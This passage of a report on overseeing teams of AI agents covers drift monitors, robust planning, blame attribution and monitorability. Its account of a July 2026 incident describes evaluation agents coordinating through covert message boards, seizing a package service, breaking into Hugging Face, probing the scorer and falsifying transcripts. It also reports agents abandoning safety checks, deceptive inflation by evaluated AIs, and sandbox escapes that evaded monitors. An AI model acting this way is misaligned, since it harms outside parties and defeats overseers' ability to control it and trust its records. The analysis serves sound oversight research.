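The matching game shows how this can happen. Suppose the monitor predicts the probability that B chooses 0. After each round it moves its prediction 1 per cent of the way towards B's current probability, and it raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 0.1. If B's probability falls by 0.0005 per round, then, ignoring random variation, the prediction trails it by at most 0.05, so B can go from 0.9 to 0.1 over 1,600 rounds without an alarm. A baseline fixed at 0.9 would trigger an alarm after about 200 rounds, but it would also do so if B had good reason to change.

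Charting each agent separately doesn't avoid the dilemma, and it adds false alarms. If each of 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

A monitor with a fixed baseline can still miss slow changes if normal behaviour varies a lot. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the velocity readings of four kinds of simulated walking robot, each a single agent that had finished training. The monitor predicted the next observation and tracked how large its errors were. It almost never raised an alarm below a certain rate of drift, but almost always did slightly above it. The drift lasted at most 700 steps, so a longer test might have exposed slower drift. When the readings drifted up and down in a regular cycle, the monitor missed the drift at every strength tested. Some alarms would also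 have come too late, because at one rate of drift a one-legged robot fell after 25 steps on average, while the monitor needed about 50 steps of data.

Designers have tried several compromises:

- In a case study from *OpenEvoShield* (2026), a monitor estimates legitimate drift and attack drift separately and adapts to them at different speeds. When a team of agents received new tools during an attack, its false-alarm rate stayed below 4.2 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent for a monitor that treated all drift alike. But such a monitor must already have judged which agents are normal, so its mistakes could enter the baseline.
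- Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, monitor language-model agents through their activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it produces an answer. The baseline is an average from runs known to be harmless. For teams that work in rounds, each new baseline can combine 70 per cent of the old one with 30 per cent from agents that the detector has just judged normal. The large share for the old baseline limits the damage if the detector misses a compromised agent, but after five rounds the original baseline accounts for only 17 per cent. For teams without common rounds, Xu and colleagues keep the baseline fixed. Detection worked about equally well in both cases, but these agents were not updating their weights as they worked.
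- *Recursive Governance* (2026) separates the decision to investigate from the decision to intervene. A score slightly above the threshold puts an agent under review, and only a score more than 50 per cent above it takes the agent offline. This makes a false alarm less costly, although a reviewer still has to work out why the agent changed.

An overseer could also keep two baselines, a moving one to catch sudden changes and a fixed checkpoint to measure how much an agent has changed in total. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* likewise concludes that a single chart is not enough. A large change from the checkpoint would not show whether the agent had learned or deteriorated, but the overseer could use it to decide when to investigate.

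### Protecting a team without finding the faulty agent

An overseer may not need to identify the faulty agent if the team can perform well whichever member fails. Suppose a heavy door opens when any two of three robots push it. If the plan is for all three to push, the door opens even if one of them does something else, whether that robot is broken, compromised or still learning.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) develops a general method for learning such plans. A central program chooses an action for every agent. A fixed but unknown group of compromised agents sees the plan and may replace its own part of it. The program observes the state, its own plan and the reward, but not who is compromised or what the agents actually did. It tries to maximise the return the team would get if the compromised agents acted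 as harmfully as possible.

The program learns which plans lead to good results despite the compromised agents, without ever identifying them. Sun and Wang prove that, if these agents always do their worst, the program's total shortfall from the best achievable worst-case return grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

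If the compromised agents do less damage than they can, the guarantee weakens, because the program can't learn how much damage is possible. For example, two plans might both earn 1 as long as a compromised agent behaves well. In one possible world, that agent could reduce the first plan's reward to 0, and in another it could do the same to the second plan. Until the agent misbehaves, the records from the two worlds are identical. Whatever mixture of plans the program chooses, its worst-case shortfall in one of the worlds is at least half a point per episode. Sun and Wang use a two-agent construction to prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem.

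Several other conditions limit the result. The program sees the full state and controls the whole team, so the method doesn't address partial observability or agents that learn independently. It also relies on a planning step for which Sun and Wang give no efficient algorithm. Even with two agents, two actions each, one state and one step per episode, their bound on the shortfall stays above the largest possible loss, and so guarantees nothing, for about the first five million episodes. The method might learn much faster in practice, but they report no experiments that would show this.

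Robustness also requires redundancy in the task. In the matching game, a compromised agent that sees the plan can always choose the opposite of its partner, so the best worst-case reward is 0. The three robots can open the door with one broken but not with two, so somebody still has to find and repair the first broken robot.

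## What do good team results and incomplete records hide?

If any two of three robots can open a door, an overseer who checks only whether it opens can't tell that one of them is broken. The teams with and without a broken robot are observationally equivalent to that overseer, meaning that their joint policies produce the same probability distribution over everything the overseer sees. More data of the same kind can't distinguish them. The overseer needs a different kind of observation, and which kind depends on the explanations the overseer is trying to distinguish.

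### Observations that separate two explanations

In the matching game, the reward is 1 in every round whether both agents always choose 0 or both always choose 1, so an overseer who sees only the reward can't tell the two cases apart. If the reward then falls to 0 and stays there, the overseer knows that one agent has switched, but not which one.

An overseer who also sees A's choices can answer both questions, as long as the rules haven't changed, because A's choice and the reward together reveal B's choice. But the record has to begin before the reward fell, so that it shows the old convention. Suppose A now chooses 1. Then A switched if the old convention was 0, and B switched if it was 1.

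When agents are unreliable, more explanations fit the same rewards. If A chooses 0 with probability ½ + x and B with probability ½ + y, they match with probability ½ + 2xy, so the rewards depend only on the product of x and y. A match rate of 82 per cent could come from two agents that each choose 0 in 90 per cent of rounds. It could also come from one agent that always chooses 0 and a partner that does so in 82 per cent of rounds and therefore causes every mismatch.

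| Two possible explanations | What looks the same | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents choose 0, or both choose 1 | A reward of 1 in every round | Either agent's choice in one round |
| A switched, or B switched | The reward falls from 1 to 0 | One agent's choices before and after the fall |
| Both agents are slightly unreliable, or only one is unreliable | A match rate of 82 per cent | How often one agent chooses 0 |
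| The agents follow one shared coin toss, or each tosses its own coin | Each agent chooses 0 half the time | The rewards, or both agents' choices paired by round |
| B switched, or the operator reversed the rule | A's choices and the rewards | B's choices |
| B always chooses 0, or B copies A's previous choice | Every choice and reward, while A keeps choosing 0 | B's saved policy, or a test in which A chooses 1 |

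In the last row, even a complete log of behaviour is not enough to tell which of two possible policies B has, because the policies differ only in a situation that never arose. The difference would matter as soon as A changed.

### A team that stops checking

In the matching game the equivalent policies are equally good, but *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a case in which one of them is much more fragile. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for situations in which an agent bears the burden of an effort that others can't see and that mainly benefits somebody else. Malenfant's Dialogue Moral Hazard Game recreates this with language-model agents, usually two.

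Each agent has a case with several options. Every option has a visible value, but one of them is unsafe, and the agent can't see which. The game then has three stages:

1. Each agent either answers a question about its own case, for an immediate reward, or pays for a query that reveals the unsafe option in its partner's case.
2. An agent that made a query can post a warning on a shared board.
3. Each agent reads the board and chooses an option. The correct choice is the safe option with the highest value.

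The score for an episode is

0.35 L + 0.15 F + 0.50 T − 0.10 Q

where L is the share of agents that answered their own question correctly, F is the share that made the correct final choice, and Q is the share that made a query. T is 1 if every final choice was correct and 0 otherwise. If both agents query, warn each other and choose correctly, they score 0.55. If they both answer their own questions and then choose wrongly, they score 0.35. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the team, but two agents that managed to choose correctly without any queries would score 1.00.

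This was possible in the standard version of the game because the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. Nobody told the agents this, but they could learn it from the scores because it held in every episode. An agent could then always choose correctly by picking the option with the second-highest visible value.

Malenfant used an optimiser called GEPA, in which a model reviews its earlier attempts and their scores, then proposes new instructions for itself while its weights stay fixed. With the new instructions, the team success of the model Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while its use of queries fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. Malenfant then kept those instructions and changed which options were unsafe. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when safety no longer depended on visible value, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was unsafe.

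Team success depends only on the final choices. As long as the pattern held, a team that checked and a team that relied on the pattern could both succeed every time, so this measure could not distinguish them. The full score favored the team that relied on the pattern, because it deducts points for each query and rewards agents for spending the time on their own questions. To notice the switch from checking to relying on the pattern, an overseer would have had to count the queries or test the team on cases without the pattern.

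Malenfant's alternative training method, CREDIT, uses pairs of cases with the same visible text but different unsafe options, so no rule based on the text alone can be right in both. It replays each case with and without the query and credits the query with the difference. Five models trained this way kept querying under all three arrangements of the unsafe options. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 completed the whole sequence almost every time, but the open-weight models still had trouble using the warnings.

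An overseer can't reliably work out an agent's hidden effort from its incentives either. In a separate experiment with scripted partners, Malenfant varied the share of the team's reward that went to the agent under test. At a query price of 0.10, querying benefits the agent itself only if its share is above 45 per cent. Across a range of prices, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never queried when its share was just below the break-even point and always did when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 queried in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where querying reduced its own payoff, although it had correctly identified which choice paid more. But this was a poor guide to its behaviour in the full game, which had no scripted partners. There, Fable's query rate was only 5.6 per cent at a price of 0.15, and its team never succeeded at any price.

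### Evaluators who see only part of the work

A person who judges an AI's work may also miss how it achieved a result. Developers often train an AI on such judgements by having people compare pairs of attempts and favouring the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when evaluators see only part of each attempt. In its model, an evaluator considers what might have happened given the part they saw, and rates the attempt by its expected value.

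Let J be the true average value of a policy and J_obs the average value that evaluators assign to it. Their ratings may be too high for some attempts and too low for others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Training as if the ratings were accurate optimizes for the policy with the highest J_obs. If the resulting policy is truly worse than the best policy, the evaluators still rate it at least as highly, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means they overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

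Suppose, for example, that an agent is installing software. A working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and evaluators who see an empty log believe there is a 60 per cent chance that the installation worked. An agent that fails and suppresses the error message is rated 0.6 instead of 0, which is deceptive inflation. An agent that succeeds but leaves an empty log is also rated 0.6. Overjustification occurs if the successful agent puts 0.2 worth of effort into a detailed log that proves its success, which raises its rating to 0.8 but lowers the true value of its work from 1 to 0.8.

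A designer who knows what the evaluators see and how they interpret it can correct for some of this. Lang and colleagues show that the ratings are sometimes enough to recover the true values, up to a constant. In other cases, different sets of values would produce exactly the same ratings, so collecting more comparisons would not resolve the ambiguity.

This work concerns one AI, but part of it applies to teams. The equation doesn't depend on the number of agents, so it also holds for a joint policy if evaluators rate the team's result as a whole. The argument about the highest-rated policy applies too, although agents that learn separately may never reach that policy. But the equation can't divide the error between the agents. One agent may fail while another writes the summary that the evaluators read, and correcting the summary wouldn't change the failing agent.

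### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's own tests attacked another company. OpenAI had far more information than team results, but it still took days to connect the agents to the attack. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each had a separate task and worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. But they could all use an internal service that supplied software packages, and they began leaving one another messages there.

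The research organisation METR investigated with a member of Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Impossible tasks were a large part of the reason. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

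The agents were being evaluated, not jointly trained. They had no shared team reward and adapted to one another through the messages they read. But OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, which made the behaviour more likely. In one run that contributed to the main model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

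OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of this on three occasions before the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a message board in an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop |
| 5 July | After heavy agent activity brings down the package service, responders find that agents have taken control of it. They shut it down, and testing resumes two days later |
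| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first break-in and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server.

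METR had a large surviving record, with the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. But one agent's transcript or result could still be misleading. Some agents agreed to experiments that risked their own tasks so that the others could learn about the scoring, and several crashed their own runs. On a list of results, these runs would look like ordinary failures. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

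The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to steal solutions to the tasks. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because many of them were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The reports also appear to conflict over whether the agents managed to falsify their records. METR found altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, where an agent had run something other than the command shown. These alterations were all small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements could both be true if the organisations looked at different logs. But METR guessed that a real scorer would have read transcripts like the ones it had, and it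 had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

Outside checks covered only part of what happened. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. The investigators spent six days on site and could not query the main model. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. To classify the transcripts, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

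The agents on the board could read about the attack as it developed, but METR found none that tried to alert a human. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) notes this finding, then examines whether training can teach agents to report.

### What monitors can rely on now

The UK AI Security Institute published *Technical primer*, a guide to monitoring, on 2 December 2026. The guide defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers know little about their limits.

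A monitor is now often a language model itself, according to a companion report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The monitor reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, alongside ordinary security tools. From tests on models before their release, Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

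*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives some of the institute's figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A transcript with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, because a model may have done more of its reasoning without writing it down.

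Monitoring actions alone has also become less dependable. In the most weakly protected of the institute's simulated sandboxes, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The monitor did not read the model's reasoning. The 45 per cent figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64 per cent of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

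OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. It bases this prediction on how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write, and acknowledges that both are imperfect measures.

For the July incident, though, written reasoning might have been enough. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running at the time, so Henry argues that the incident was not a failure of monitoring. Henry also warns that these agents were trying to edit the transcripts a monitor would read. METR's findings partly ease this worry, because the agents aimed to falsify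 their recorded actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

Henry would prefer monitors that also read a model's activations, which are its internal computations. Nobody appears to have read them during the incident. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) now lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

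OpenAI's claim about the extra day is an estimate it made after the event, when it knew what to look for. The estimate also assumes that the security team would have acted on the alert. On 27 June, responders had already traced an alert to agents using a message board, and the evaluation was allowed to continue.

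## How can blame for a team's failure be divided?

An overseer with a complete record of a failure still has to decide how much each agent contributed to it. When agent A chooses 0 and agent B chooses 1 in the matching game, the overseer can see the whole round, but either agent could have prevented the mismatch. Researchers have proposed several methods for dividing the blame, which give different results even in a game this small. Nearly all of these methods assume that the agents' policies are fixed.

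### Credit and blame

Training methods already divide a shared reward among agents, a task known as credit assignment. This is meant to help the agents learn, so the credit only has to rank each agent's own actions correctly. Adding 5 to the credit for all of an agent's actions would not change which action it prefers. Blame is used for accountability, so it has to be comparable across agents, and zero blame has to mean that an agent contributed nothing to the failure.

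Accurate blame can also be a poor learning signal. After the mismatch, either agent would have gained 1 by switching alone. If both act on that information at once, they swap choices and mismatch again.

Researchers use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, both to train teams and to assess agents' contributions afterwards, as *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. *CARGO* (2026), a training method for cooperative driving, uses two scores. An agent's causal contribution depends on whether its actions help or hinder good actions by others, and shapes the incentives to cooperate. Its causal responsibility is the risk it could have avoided by acting more safely, and guides the updates to its policy. This may well make driving safer, but it also trains agents to keep their responsibility scores low, which makes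 the score a less independent measure for an overseer investigating a crash.

### Dividing a loss in average performance

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from a team's inefficiency, which is the best achievable return minus the actual one:

Δ = J(π*) − J(π)

Here J is the expected return, π the agents' actual joint policy and π* the best one. For any group S of agents, Δ_S is the most that the group could add to the return by changing its own policies while everyone else's stayed the same. They compare five ways of turning these numbers into blame:

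- **Marginal contribution** gives agent i a blame of Δᵢ, the improvement it could have made alone.
- **The Shapley value** comes from imagining that somebody corrects the agents one at a time. Whenever an agent joins the corrected group, the group chooses its best policies together. The agent's blame is the improvement when it joins, averaged over all possible orders.
- **The Banzhaf index** also averages the improvement when an agent joins a group, but it gives every group equal weight.
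- **Max-efficient rationality** assigns as much blame as possible without letting any group's total exceed Δ_S.
- **Average participation** takes each group in turn and splits its Δ_S equally among the members who can make a difference to at least one group. It then averages over all the groups.

In the matching game with A at 0 and B at 1, the team loses 1. Either agent alone could have recovered the whole loss, so marginal contribution gives each a blame of 1, and the total is twice the loss. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the agents could be corrected. In each order, the first agent corrected accounts for the whole improvement and the second adds nothing, so each gets a blame of 0.5.

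Now suppose the team earns 1 if both agents choose 1, 0.5 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. Both choose 0, so the team earns 0.5 less than it could have. Neither agent can improve the result by switching alone, because their choices would then differ. Marginal contribution therefore assigns no blame to either agent. The Shapley value assigns each agent 0.25 of the blame, because the agent that switches second gains the missing 0.5, and each agent is second in half of the possible orders.

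| Method | A chooses 0, B chooses 1 (loss of 1) | Both choose the worse match (loss of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value or Banzhaf index | 0.5 each | 0.25 each |
| Max-efficient rationality | Any split that adds up to 1 | 0 each |
| Average participation | 0.5 each | 0.08 each |

The Banzhaf index equals the Shapley value for two agents but not for larger teams. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the methods on four agents that move through a graph and choose the upper or lower level at every step. The team earns 1 at a step if enough agents choose the lower level and loses 1 otherwise, and all four always choose the upper one. The definitions imply the following totals, as a share of the team's loss:

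| Agents who must change | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 150% | 73% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 150% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

The more coordination a task needs, the less an overseer learns from asking what each agent could have done alone.

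### Properties that conflict

Which method is best depends on what the overseer wants from it. Triantafyllou and colleagues list desirable properties and prove which methods have them:

| Property | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: total blame never exceeds the loss | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
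| Efficiency: total blame equals the loss | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker form |
| Rationality: no group's blame exceeds what it could have gained | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Symmetry: equal contributions bring equal blame | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance: agents who contribute nothing get no blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution monotonicity: blame depends only on an agent's marginal contributions and never falls as they grow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
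| Performance monotonicity: an agent's blame never rises when it does as well or better with the same teammates | Yes | No | No | No | Weaker form |

The Shapley value is the only method with efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity, but it lacks performance monotonicity. For example, suppose the reward when both agents choose 0 is lowered to 0.4, and B always chooses 0. If A chooses 1, the team earns nothing and A's Shapley blame is 0.2. If A switches to 0, the team earns 0.4, but A's blame rises to 0.3. This happens because the Shapley value also counts how well A's policy would work with a better partner, and choosing 1 with such a partner would have earned the full reward. An agent that wanted to minimise its blame would therefore choose 1 and leave the team with nothing. Average participation avoids this problem here, since A's blame falls from 0.3 to 0.1 when it switches from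 1 to 0.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. The heavy door that opens only if two robots push it shows why. Suppose robot B never pushes and an open door is worth 1. If A pushes, the failure is entirely B's, so invariance requires that A's blame be 0. If A doesn't push either, the two robots are in the same position, so by efficiency and symmetry each must get 0.5 of the blame. But the door stays shut in both cases, and under performance monotonicity, A's blame can't rise when the result is the same.

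The property looks doubtful in this example, because it requires equal blame for a robot that pushes and one that doesn't. It has practical appeal because, if penalties depend on blame, an agent or its developer should not be able to escape them by making the team do worse. Average participation satisfies a weaker version of the property, which only compares cases where the same agents could make a difference.

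Another property, Blackstone consistency, matters when the overseer has to estimate the policies from limited data. A method has this property if it never gives an agent more blame than the agent would get if the overseer knew the policies exactly. The name comes from the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

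In the ordinary matching game, suppose B always chooses 0 and A does so 90 per cent of the time. A's Shapley blame is 0.1. If the overseer estimates A's rate at 80 per cent from a short log, A's blame doubles to 0.2. The overseer could instead consider every rate that fits the log, say from 70 to 95 per cent, and assign A the lowest blame that any of them implies, which is 0.05. This protects A from excess blame as long as the true rate is within the range, but it leaves half of the loss unexplained.

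None of the five methods is Blackstone consistent if the overseer just uses its best estimate of the policies, but Triantafyllou and colleagues give cautious versions of all of them. In their experiments, methods that assign more total blame tended to be less robust to uncertainty. The cautious versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality did badly on both total blame and robustness, and assigned no blame at all even when the possible errors in the estimate were fairly small.

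All of these methods also need a lot of computation. A team of 20 agents contains over a million groups, and the overseer would have to find the best policies for each. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that every agent sees the full state, but under partial observability, finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete. In a large system, the overseer may therefore not even know Δ.

### What an agent could have prevented

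Sometimes nobody could have ruled out the failure. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, so they crash. The first car fails to stop 20 per cent of the time when it brakes, and the second fails 60 per cent of the time. One car stopping is enough to avoid the crash, so if both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent.

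Their braking could have reduced the chance of a crash by 0.88, which is the total that Mu and Najib divide. Braking by the first car alone would have reduced it by 0.8, and braking by the second alone by 0.4. The Shapley value then gives

first car: ½ × 0.8 + ½ × (0.88 − 0.4) = 0.64
second car: ½ × 0.4 + ½ × (0.88 − 0.8) = 0.24

Both cars did the same thing, but the first has more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work.

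*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent is responsible only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Neither car had one, so neither would be responsible for the crash. In the matching game, no agent can guarantee a match without knowing its partner's choice, so no agent would be responsible for a mismatch. This definition keeps agents from being blamed for what others do, but it is of little use to an overseer whose team fails mainly through poor coordination.

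### Which actions caused one failure?

Inefficiency is an average over everything that might happen under a joint policy, but after a single crash, an overseer usually wants to know which actions caused it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this question for agents with partial views.

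A Dec-POMDP gives the probability of each next state, which isn't enough to determine what would have happened in one particular run. They therefore rewrite it as a structural causal model, in which every state, observation and action is a fixed function of earlier events and a noise term. For example,

Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

where Sₜ is the state, Aₜ₋₁ the joint action before it and Uₜ the noise. All the randomness is in the noise. To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, one takes the noise values from the actual run, replaces the action and recomputes everything that follows.

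The simplest test for a cause is the but-for test, which is also standard in law. An action, or a smallest possible set of actions, is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. If the assassin had not acted at the first chance, they would have poisoned the water at the second, and the victim would still have died. Both actions have to change to save the victim, so the but-for test counts the assassin's inaction at the second chance as part of the cause of death.

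An influential definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl avoids this by allowing us to hold some of the other actions fixed. If we hold fixed that the assassin did not poison the water at the second chance, the victim would have lived had the assassin not poisoned it at the first, so the first poisoning is the cause, as one would expect.

But holding actions fixed can make an innocent agent count as a cause. In another example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. With the assassin's choice held fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's action counts as a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition. But the bodyguard could not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have responded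 to an antidote in the wine by poisoning the water.

Triantafyllou and colleagues solve both problems by tracking each agent's information state, the information on which it based its decision. They begin with a smallest set of changes to the agents' actions that would have prevented the outcome. An action in that set is part of the cause only if the agent that took it would have had the same information after the changes. Otherwise, the action becomes a contingency, a condition under which the cause made a difference.

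In the case with two chances, if the assassin hadn't poisoned the water at the first chance, it would have been unpoisoned at the second. The assassin's inaction at the second chance is therefore a contingency, and the first poisoning is the cause. In the bodyguard's case, changing the assassin's choice is enough to save the victim, and the assassin would have had the same information when making the changed choice, so the assassin's action is a cause and the bodyguard's isn't.

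An agent's degree of responsibility depends on its share of the actions that would have to change. Under an older formula by Hana Chockler and Halpern, the assassin who would have tried again has a degree of ½, because two actions have to change and only one of them is a cause. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of 1, so the more determined assassin looks less responsible. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting an agent's own contingencies, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

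One test of the definitions used a team version of the card game Goofspiel. In each round, two teams of two players bid cards for a prize, and the higher total wins. The players followed simple fixed rules, and the analysis covered 250 games that one team failed to win. With six cards per player, that team took 12 actions per game. In at least half of these games, Halpern and Pearl's definition wrongly counted as causes two or more actions that should have been contingencies, and the but-for test did so for three or more. Correcting such errors changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50 to 112 percentage points in the worst games, depending on the formula used to calculate responsibility.

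Even with a fixed definition of a cause, the division of responsibility depends on the formula. In one five-round game that ended in a draw, 19 combinations of causes and conditions met the definition. Most of the responsibility fell on one player when the formula counted only distinct causes. It shifted to the teammate as the formula also took into account the number of alternative actions, the contingencies and the size of the improvement.

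Exhaustive search for causes soon becomes impractical. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, report that it could take more than 10 billion simulated steps for a single ten-round game of Euchre, a card game. Their tree search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 steps, but only when it was given the noise. When it had to infer the noise from the record, it often missed the correct answer, and more computing time could not make up for the missing information.

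### When the data cannot show what would have happened

An overseer who lacks the noise values may be unable to answer the question. For example, a door might have a left and a right handle, each of which opens it half the time. If a robot tries the left handle and the door stays shut, the overseer can't tell from this whether the right handle would have opened it.

Suppose the robot tries one of a door's two handles and it jams. If a single hidden fault jams both handles, the other would certainly have failed too. If a hidden latch always blocks exactly one handle, the other would certainly have worked. If the handles jam independently, there is a 50 per cent chance that the other would have worked. All three doors produce the same data, however often the robot tries, as long as it can try only one handle at a time and the fault or latch resets at random before each attempt. The data therefore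 cannot show whether the other handle would have worked, and statisticians call such an answer non-identifiable. Whether the overseer blames the robot for its choice depends on which causal model they assume.

The Goofspiel study dealt with this by choosing one family of causal models, called Gumbel-Max. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses a different assumption, noise monotonicity. Under this assumption, the possible outcomes have a fixed order, and a higher noise value never leads to a lower outcome, whichever action the agent takes. If "shut" ranks below "open" in the door example, an attempt that failed with the left handle would also have failed with the right one. If the right handle worked 80 per cent of the time instead, it would have opened the door in 60 per cent of the cases in which the left one failed.

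Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the effects they study are identifiable if noise monotonicity holds. But this assumption is compatible with any pattern of ordinary data, so researchers can't use such data to check whether it holds. In a simulation where the correct order for the assumption was known, using a wrong order could cause large errors.

### Effects that pass through other agents

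Even if the overseer knows what would have happened had an agent acted differently, the agent's action may have changed the outcome mainly through how others reacted. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a simulation of sepsis treatment in which an AI recommends a treatment at each step and a clinician can override it. Suppose the patient dies, and a different recommendation would have prevented the death. The alternative treatment may have been better for the patient, or recommending it may just have prompted the clinician to override the AI.

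To separate these explanations, they define an agent-specific effect by comparing three versions of events:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation and everyone responds naturally. The analyst notes what the clinician does.
2. Everything happens as it actually did.
3. The AI keeps to its actual recommendations, but the clinician takes the actions noted in version 1.

The difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2 is the effect that passes through the clinician, and it was often large. At one fairly high level of trust in the AI, some alternative recommendations would have raised the chance of success by more than 80 percentage points. For close to 40 per cent of these, the effect through the clinician alone was above 75 points.

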